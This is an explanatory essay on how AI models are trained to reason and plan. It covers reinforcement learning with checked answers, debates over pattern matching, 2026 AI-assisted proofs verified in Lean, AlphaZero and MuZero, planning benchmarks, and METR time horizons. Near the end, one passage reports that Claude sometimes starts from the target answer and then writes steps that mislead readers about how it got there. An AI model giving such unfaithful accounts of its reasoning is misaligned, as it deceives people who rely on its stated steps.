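Prompting relies on whatever skill at writing steps a model picked up from human text. Developers can also train that skill directly with reinforcement learning, without anyone having to write out worked solutions. They take a problem with a known answer, let the model write several attempts, have a program check each final answer, and adjust the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. For programming problems, the checking program runs the code on test cases.

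OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, was the first public model known for this kind of training. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, with one attempt at each. The earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to write before answering. OpenAI published neither the training method nor the full chains of thought.

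The Chinese company DeepSeek published both a method and a model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The method, group relative policy optimisation, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. To keep the changes small, training limits how far each update can move a token's probability and penalizes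 drifting from a reference model.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none wrong |

Rare successes and rare failures both produce large updates. If every attempt at a problem succeeds or every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing, so it needs problems that it already solves some of the time. The method also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a chain of thought contains a mistake but still reaches the right number, training reinforces the mistake along with the rest.

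DeepSeek first applied the method to a pretrained model with no further training on worked solutions. It rewarded the model only for answering correctly and for marking off its reasoning from its answer. This version, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer among 64 attempts. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly rechecked earlier steps. Its reasoning also mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1 itself, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples and alternated between reinforcement learning and training on selected solutions. R1 scored 79.8% on the same exam, about level with the version of o1 available at the time.

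*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek's pretrained model already stopped to reconsider its work before any reinforcement learning, so some of what looked like newly learned behaviour was not new. The paper also found a flaw in DeepSeek's training objective, which divides by the length of each attempt and so penalises a long wrong answer less per token than a short one. This encourages longer wrong answers and may explain part of the growth in chain length, though the rise in accuracy is real.

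### The claim that the models only match patterns

Many critics accept these scores but argue that the models only match patterns. On this view, a model matches a problem to similar ones in its training data and assembles an answer from remembered pieces, without working out whether each step follows. The claim is testable because, if it is true, accuracy should drop when someone changes irrelevant details of a problem or makes it longer than the problems in the training data.

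*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested the first prediction. The researchers turned school math problems into templates, varied the names and numbers, and in some versions added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis. Accuracy on problems with such remarks fell by up to 65%, though o1-preview's fell by only about 17.5%.

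Subtracting the kiwis is what we would expect from pattern matching, since a number mentioned late in a school problem is usually meant to be used. But people also make this kind of mistake, and training for reasoning reduced it in the models. This weakens the claim that the models can solve problems only by pattern matching.

### Puzzles that get longer

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), also from Apple, examines the second prediction. The researchers chose four puzzles because they could control the length of each one and check every move with a program. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten. The other three puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers,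 ferrying people across a river under restrictions, and rearranging stacks of blocks.

The team compared reasoning models with versions that did not write long chains of thought, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, on 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The ordinary models did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero for both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five discs and failed on ten. As puzzles approached the size at which they failed, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains, even though they were well within their token limit. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped.

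Alex Lawsen wrote the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), with Claude Opus. It began partly as a joke and contained errors of its own, but two of its objections had substance. First, the models had to list every move, and the longest lists exceeded their output limits. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen discs, several models wrote a correct one. Second, the test marked models as failing on some river puzzles that have no solution, because a boat for three cannot get six or more pairs of people across.

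The objection about river crossings undermines much of the original evidence. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated the test using only solvable puzzles, and models solved ones with more than a hundred pairs. The objection about output limits explains less. At ten tokens a move, a Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs needs more than 300,000 tokens, well over the 64,000 limit, but one with ten discs needs only about 10,000. The same paper still found failures at around eight discs when models worked through the puzzle in stages.

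Accumulated small errors could account for much of the remaining collapse. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it has a 73% chance of completing all 31 moves for five discs. That chance falls to 8% for the 255 moves of eight discs, and to about 1 in 30,000 for ten discs. This doesn't explain why the chains got shorter, but it means a model could score zero on a long puzzle while getting nearly every step right.

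*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) split the Tower of Hanoi into single moves, sampled several answers for each, and accepted a move once it was far enough ahead in the vote. The system solved twenty discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The prompts supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested how well the system carried out a known procedure and gives little evidence about whether a model can find one.

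Finding the steps is harder, as *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, October 2025) found with a collection of problems named DeepRD. In some of the problems, the task is to choose the first road toward a destination on a map of one-way roads. If every wrong road ends at the next junction, the choice takes little searching, but if the wrong roads run on for fifty junctions, the traveller has to look fifty junctions ahead to make it. DeepRD varies this distance in both map problems and proofs written in ordinary language. Reasoning models did very well up to some distance, then their accuracy dropped abruptly.

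The researchers also measured how much searching such problems require in large real collections of facts and proofs. Most cases fell within the range the models could handle, but a small share lay well beyond it. Existing tests had looked nearly solved because they contained few hard cases. The models date from 2025, so the exact distances are out of date, but the study makes a good case that a high average score is a poor guide to performance on the longest problems. It also supports a weaker version of the pattern-matching claim, that models do carry out steps but become unreliable when a problem needs more searching than the problems they were trained on.

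### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

A related dispute is about where the skill comes from. Reinforcement learning rewards attempts that the model itself produced, so perhaps it only makes a pretrained model choose its good solutions more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*

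They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose that a pretrained model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 5% of the time, and that after reinforcement learning it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the pretrained model 17.5%. With a hundred attempts at each, the pretrained model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only A and averages 50%.

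Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several model families and in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the pretrained ones caught up and overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. Given enough attempts, the pretrained models could already solve nearly everything the trained ones could, and training had narrowed the range of solutions the models tried. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions could solve problems it could not solve before.

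One weakness is that a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one. Yue and colleagues read some of the chains for hard problems and found valid reasoning in most cases. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) used another model to judge the reasoning and counted an attempt only if both the chain and the answer were correct. On that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on some tests even at large k.

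Others argued that the training runs had been too short or too narrow. For *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some puzzles that the pretrained model failed on every attempt, and it improved most where the pretrained model had been weakest. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan and colleagues ran a cleaner test with invented operations on strings of letters, which could not have appeared in pretraining data. They first taught a model each operation separately, then used reinforcement learning on pairs of operations to teach it to combine them. The model could then also solve longer combinations that it had not been trained on.

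These results are reasonably consistent. Short training runs on familiar mathematics mostly sharpen the abilities a model gained in pretraining, while longer runs on suitable problems can teach it to combine old skills in new ways. Sharpening is valuable in either case to a user who takes the first answer, but pass@k is more relevant to someone who can make thousands of attempts and reliably recognise a correct one. Generating many attempts and checking them is roughly how AI systems came to do research mathematics in 2026.

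### Open problems in 2026

An open problem tests the pattern-matching claim better than an exam does, because there is no existing solution for a model to remember. In May, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known open problem, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. At the start of August, OpenAI published ten advances on long-standing problems and put the total cost of the tokens needed to find them at about $2,000, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. In September, OpenAI's internal model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down and give a fluid infinite speed, Scientific American reported.

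On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports 722 papers with more than 372 full or partial proofs of open problems, about 300 of them formally verified. Understanding AI instead counts 706 significant results. Each proof took around three hours of computing.

Anthropic has described one result from this period in unusual detail. It concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the zeta function. The function's inputs are points on a plane, and the points where it equals zero determine how the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter for primes lie on one vertical line. If they do, the standard estimate for the number of primes below x is never off by much more than the square root of x. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate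 would be off by less than about 1.1 million.

Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line. In August an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%, Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had asked it to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which were copies of itself. His later messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going".

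Two subagents developed the central ideas and 13 contributed to them. Thirty tried to develop new ideas without success, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. The subagents tested claims numerically against known zeros, looked for counterexamples, searched 54 papers to see whether the result was already known, and proved it again from scratch. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens. Two Anthropic mathematicians then studied the proof, two outside experts examined the paper, and Claude and another employee produced a version of the proof that a computer could check.

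The proof combines recent work by four mathematicians with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Nobody had combined them before, and doing so required a new argument about the whole space of functions involved. Sumner supplied no mathematics, so this is also the clearer evidence of what Claude can do without an expert's guidance. Anthropic didn't expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

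### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Few people had expected one so soon. In October, Terence Tao, one of the most respected living mathematicians, had suggested that people and AI together might prove it by 2050. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven Millennium Prize problems, and according to Understanding AI, forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of the year.

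Alpöge chose the approach. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier setting that resembles the whole numbers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov's method uses a technique from calculus that has no direct counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with other crucial steps and wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". The collaboration took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

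This division of labour makes it harder to judge the model by the proof. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes that Alpöge had prepared for the problem for years and has not disclosed his prompts or how much computing he used. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared Alpöge and the model to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in remarks that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces from The New York Times. The August result involved far less human direction but was a much smaller achievement.

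The proof was about 17 million lines long, in some 175,000 files, and was written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. That is about seven times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. A small program called the kernel checks whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the kernel, which follows fixed logical rules, with language models, which tend to accept arguments that merely look right.

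Such a check can go wrong in two main ways. The code may prove a statement that differs from the famous one, or the kernel may have a bug. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug that let Lean accept a bogus proof short enough to fit in a screenshot. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

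The Lean and Mathlib communities dealt with both problems within a day. Their joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) prints in full, sets out four checks:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
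- Several checkers accepted the exported proof, including Lean's official kernel and others that third parties had written in different programming languages.

Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound. A bug would have gone undetected only if all of these programs had missed it.

The size of the code was a poor measure of the argument's difficulty. Volunteers found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the code and that the rest built the mathematical tools it needed. They could remove only about 8% by deleting unused parts, and the trimmed version would not compile. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge explained on 23 November that he was joking when he said a written version ran to 250,000 pages, a figure many newspapers repeated.

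Two days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, and a more readable one with about 300,000. Sernau first replaced each definition with its full contents, which turned the proof into one long argument. He and Claude could then find repetition that had been hidden across separate files, simplify it, and put the result back into definitions. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. According to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, Claude wrote all the code and people suggested directions. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server, and the short version takes an hour or two on an ordinary computer.

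The shortening is itself evidence of reasoning, because producing a version less than half a percent as long that still passes every checker requires many correct decisions about which steps matter. Lean made this safe to attempt by rejecting any simplification that broke the argument.

Mathematicians are still working out why the proof works. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who independently checked the compact version, has set out the core of the argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* says the argument links the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions, and builds objects that must be divisible by very large numbers yet can't be very large. Two longer accounts in ordinary mathematical language run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the writing, and no independent person has reviewed either in full.

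This matters to mathematicians because they wanted an explanation at least as much as an answer. Tao said that "we’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did" (quoted in The New Indian Express, *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*). Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. They object that the proof gives people too little understanding, but they don't dispute its logic, and Rubinstein's outline suggests that the explanation may follow.

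### Checked proofs and unchecked answers

This evidence refutes the claim that language models can only reproduce remembered solutions. Claude could not have remembered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one, and every step of a proof in Lean has to be correct. Claude solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and it did so by reasoning, in the sense of reaching an answer through steps that build on earlier ones. The pattern-matching claim can now only be about how quickly accuracy falls as problems get longer or less familiar.

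A checked proof is much weaker evidence of how often a model is right. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts. With a perfect checker, 3,000 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one correct proof, which the checker will identify. Without a checker, someone who believes the model's first reply will be wrong 99.9% of the time. The 650 failed ideas in August were harmless because Claude could test and discard them.

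Few fields have a checker like Lean. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that AI will take over purely deductive subjects first, because physics and biology need experiments to decide between consistent theories. It notes that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failure proves little, but the distinction is plausible, and it also applies to training. The kind of reinforcement learning used for DeepSeek-R1 needs a program that can grade answers, and nobody has one for legal advice or career choices.

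Even the Riemann proof came with an unchecked explanation. In the four-page note announcing it, Alpöge described the steps Claude had worked out, relying on a machine-written summary. He warned in a footnote that his description "might make zero sense" and referred readers to the Lean code.

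## Planning: choosing actions by their consequences

A proof is right if every step follows from earlier ones. A plan also has to be right about what will happen when someone carries it out, so a planner needs a world model as well as sound reasoning. Formally, it chooses the sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, a_H with the highest value of

E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

where H is the number of steps it looks ahead and r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. E is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities that the world model gives them. The reward can be any score, such as points in a game or minutes saved on a journey.

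Suppose action A gives a reward of 5 now and nothing later, while action B gives 1 now and 9 later. A system that reacts only to the immediate reward picks A, while a planner compares the totals, 5 and 10, and picks B.

A system can also learn to pick B without planning. After enough trial and error, it may have a stored estimate that B is worth 10 in total, and it can choose B without predicting anything. A good choice on a familiar problem therefore doesn't show whether a system planned. The two kinds of system behave differently when circumstances change. Suppose both learn that the later payment for B has dropped from 9 to 2. The planner recalculates, finds that B is now worth 3, and switches to A. The other system keeps choosing B until the lower payments have reduced its estimate.

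Comparing every sequence soon becomes impossible. If a game offers 30 moves each turn, a program that looks ten moves ahead has 30¹⁰ sequences to compare, or about 590 trillion. A practical planner has to select which ones to examine.

### How AlphaZero searches

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, combined a neural network with a search through a tree of possible games. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value, which is its estimate of the final result. The tree starts from the current position and branches with each possible move. To choose a move, the program runs many simulations, each with three stages:

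1. It follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position it has not evaluated yet.
2. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds it to the tree.
3. The program goes back along the path, updating each move's average value and adding one to its visit count.

After the simulations, the program favours the move it visited most. It chooses the opponent's moves in the tree by the same rule as its own, but from the opponent's point of view.

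The rule for following moves in the first stage determines which parts of the tree the program examines. At each position s, it takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the move's average value so far, and P(s,a) is the probability the network gave it. N(s,a) counts the visits to that move, and N(s) counts the visits to all moves from the position. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly with the number of visits. The program adds a bonus to each move's average value, and the bonus is large for moves that the network gave a high probability but the search has rarely tried.

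Suppose a position has three moves and the program has run 100 simulations from it:

| Move | Average value | Network's probability | Visits | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.55 | 0.6 | 80 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.3 | 18 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Z | 0.40 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.82 |

The next simulation tries Z, although it has the lowest average value, because two visits are weak evidence against it. If two more visits leave its average unchanged, its total falls to 0.65 and the program tries Y next. A bad move therefore uses up only a few simulations, and a good move that the network scored too low can still be chosen.

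The network starts with random weights. As the program plays itself, training adjusts the network to predict the winner and to match the share of visits that the search gave each move. Because the search looks ahead, it usually picks better moves than the network would alone, so the network improves by learning to match it. The improved network then makes the next searches better.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 and drew the other 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from choosing better positions to examine.

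### How MuZero learned its own model

AlphaZero's world model was perfect because programmers supplied the rules. During a search, the rules told it which moves were legal, what position each move led to, and when the game had ended. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, had to learn a substitute. It uses three learned functions:

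- The representation function turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

The search works much as before, except that the program calls the dynamics function where AlphaZero would apply the rules. To train the functions, the researchers ran the model five steps ahead from positions in recorded play, using the actions MuZero had taken. They then adjusted the weights to bring the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities closer to the observed rewards, the later results and the probabilities produced by the search. The hidden state didn't have to contain enough information to redraw the board, so the model could ignore any detail that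 didn't help predict these three quantities.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also beat the best earlier method, which did not plan, in 42 of 57 Atari video games. At Go, it kept improving with searches a hundred times longer than those it had trained with. In the Atari games, the gains from longer searches levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, presumably because the learned model was less accurate there.

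MuZero also played the Atari games well without searching, by choosing the move its network rated highest. By the end of training, the network had learned much of what searching would have added, which makes it harder to distinguish planning from reacting.

### Why these planners stayed narrow

The AlphaZero algorithm could learn many games, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each one. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

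The method also needs a clear score and a way to practise many times. A chess program can play millions of games, and the rules determine who won each one. MuZero didn't know the rules in advance, but it still learned by playing the real games. It used 20 billion frames for an Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. A company can't practise product launches on that scale, and people would disagree about how to score them.

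Language models have nearly the opposite strengths. Their training text describes a vast range of actions and consequences, but they have no built-in tree search.

### Three places where a plan can be

People who disagree about whether language models plan are often looking in different places.

| Where the plan is | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A search inside a program | AlphaZero's tree of games | Read the code |
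| Text that a model writes | A list of moves that solves a puzzle | Carry out the moves and see whether they reach the goal |
| A network's internal activity | A rhyme chosen before the line is written | Change the activity and see whether the output changes |

Writing a plan, comparing alternatives and preparing for later output can occur separately. A language model may write a valid plan by following a familiar procedure, without comparing alternatives. It may also prepare for a later word without writing anything about it. It can also call a conventional planning program, which does the search outside the model. Most tests of language models have examined written plans because they are the easiest to check.

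### PlanBench and the disguised blocks

*PlanBench* (2022) is a collection of planning tests for language models. In its best-known puzzle, Blocksworld, the model has to list moves that turn a starting arrangement of blocks into a goal arrangement, such as a stack with red on blue on yellow. The model can move only one block at a time and can't take a block from under another. GPT-4 and an earlier OpenAI model failed on most versions of the test.

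Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which built PlanBench, also made a disguised version of its block-stacking problems called Mystery Blocksworld. It replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words, so that "pick up" might become "attack", but leaves the logic unchanged. The renaming doesn't affect a conventional planner, but a model that relies on remembered text about stacking blocks should do much worse.

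Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave both versions to a range of models. Each version had 600 problems with three to five blocks and solutions of at most 16 moves. These are the scores without a worked example in the prompt:

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

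The drop is strong evidence that GPT-4 and Llama weren't working from the stated rules. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the disguised words back, GPT-4 solved only 10%. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained with checked rewards, was much better but still far from reliable. It solved 37.3% when the researchers replaced the names with random strings, and 23.6% of ordinary Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 moves. When the goal was impossible, it identified this only 27% of the time and usually wrote a plan anyway. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 problems in each version, taking about a quarter of a second on each.

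Newer models have surpassed these results. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on its own, averaged 97% on four PlanBench sets, including Mystery Blocksworld. Such small problems are now too easy to distinguish the best models.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, therefore used much larger problems, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, so the language models could not have seen the solutions. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per task.

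| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition winner | 234 | 234 |

Some of Gemini's success with random strings could come from memory, since its written reasoning showed that it recognised four of the eight disguised domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. But with random strings it solved a net seven fewer tasks in the four domains it recognised, and also seven fewer in the four it did not. If recognising a puzzle had been essential, the drop should have been far larger in the unrecognised domains.

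Results also varied widely between domains. Gemini solved all 45 tasks in a domain with repetitive patterns of actions, but only 16 of 45 in one about planetary rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The conventional planners often needed only seconds on one processor core, while the language models used orders of magnitude more energy. The test accepted any valid plan, and conventional planners are still well ahead at finding the shortest one.

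When a test accepts any valid plan, it is harder to tell how the model found its plan. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, which always works and requires little comparison of alternatives. Gemini can produce long plans whose steps fit together, but a valid plan alone doesn't show that the model searched as AlphaZero does.

### Should a separate program check the plan?

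Kambhampati proposes that language models suggest plans and other programs verify them. In his group's design, LLM-Modulo, a model writes a plan and a checker tests it against the rules. If the plan fails, the model tries again. The system outputs only plans that pass. In an earlier test, this approach solved 82% of a set of Blocksworld problems, at a time when the models alone did much worse.

His group wanted a checker partly because it thought language models retrieved approximate matches from their training data and could not plan reliably by themselves. The results for Gemini undermine this reason for puzzles with fully stated rules. The group's other reason was that a model cannot guarantee a correct plan, however good its average score. That still holds, because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks.

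Outside help also makes less difference to some models than it used to. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* describes a system in which language models translate a problem into a formal planning language for a conventional planner to solve. The system made almost no difference for Gemini 3 Flash, but it raised the average score of the small model GPT-5 mini from 76.6% to 91.6%. With it, GPT-5.4 reached 100% on three of the four problem sets, much better than it did alone.

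Like Lean, a plan checker works only on problems that someone has described formally, and it guarantees only that a plan works in the world as described. If the description omits that a bridge is closed, the checker will accept a route across it.

### Plans inside the network

A language model could also plan without writing the plan down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such unwritten planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, while it wrote rhyming couplets. They used another neural network to break the model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as rabbits.

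In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it". Features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, rather than only when it needed the final word. The model then wrote a line ending with "rabbit". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* also describes this example.

To test whether the early activity affected the line, the researchers altered that activity. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended with "green" and no longer rhymed. The same kind of intervention at other points in the text had no effect. The activity at the line break therefore helped cause both the last word and the words leading up to it.

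This is planning in a limited sense. The model chose an end point and wrote toward it, looking only one short line ahead. The experiment doesn't show that it predicted the results of several possible lines and picked the best.

Other models may not work the same way. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied how three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, write rhyming couplets. They trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from a model's internal activity at the line break, which worked in all three families and better in larger models. They then tested whether the models used this information by replacing the activity with activity from another run, and found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on it. A model can contain information about a future word without using it to choose what to write, so finding that information is weaker evidence of a plan than changing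 it and seeing the output change.

Internal plans can also conflict with written ones. A commenter on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, noted that Claude sometimes approaches a calculation the way it approached the poem, starting from the number the answer should be and then finding steps that lead there. Those steps would mislead a reader who took them as a record of how Claude reached the answer.

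### How long a task can a model finish?

Puzzles and couplets are much shorter than most useful work. To evaluate AI systems on longer tasks, the nonprofit METR uses a 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. This is the length of task a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, because the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model can run.

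METR paid skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the staff run a model six times on each task, look for cheating, and fit a logistic curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length. One way to write the curve is

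odds of success = (h / t)ᵏ

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the odds are 1 to 1, which is 50%.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These values imply that k is almost exactly 1, so the curve predicts 66% success on a half-hour task, 20% on a four-hour task and 11% on an eight-hour task.

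The same paper offers a simple explanation for the curve's shape. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its success rate halves with each additional 59 minutes of task length. It would then have an 80% chance of success on 19-minute tasks, fairly close to the measured 15 minutes. On either curve, it could be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than a minute.

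Kwa and colleagues put OpenAI's o3 horizon at about 110 minutes and found that the leading horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Progress then sped up. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which summarises METR's figures as of October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours and puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

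Time horizons also help separate the work models do in writing from the work they do internally. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests models that must answer without a chain of thought. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and this kind of horizon has doubled only about once a year. The questions come from 43 other benchmarks, so the figure isn't directly comparable with METR's 12 hours. Still, the gap is so large that models probably do most of the work on long tasks through text and tools, and only short stretches of it inside the network.

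### How far to trust the time horizon

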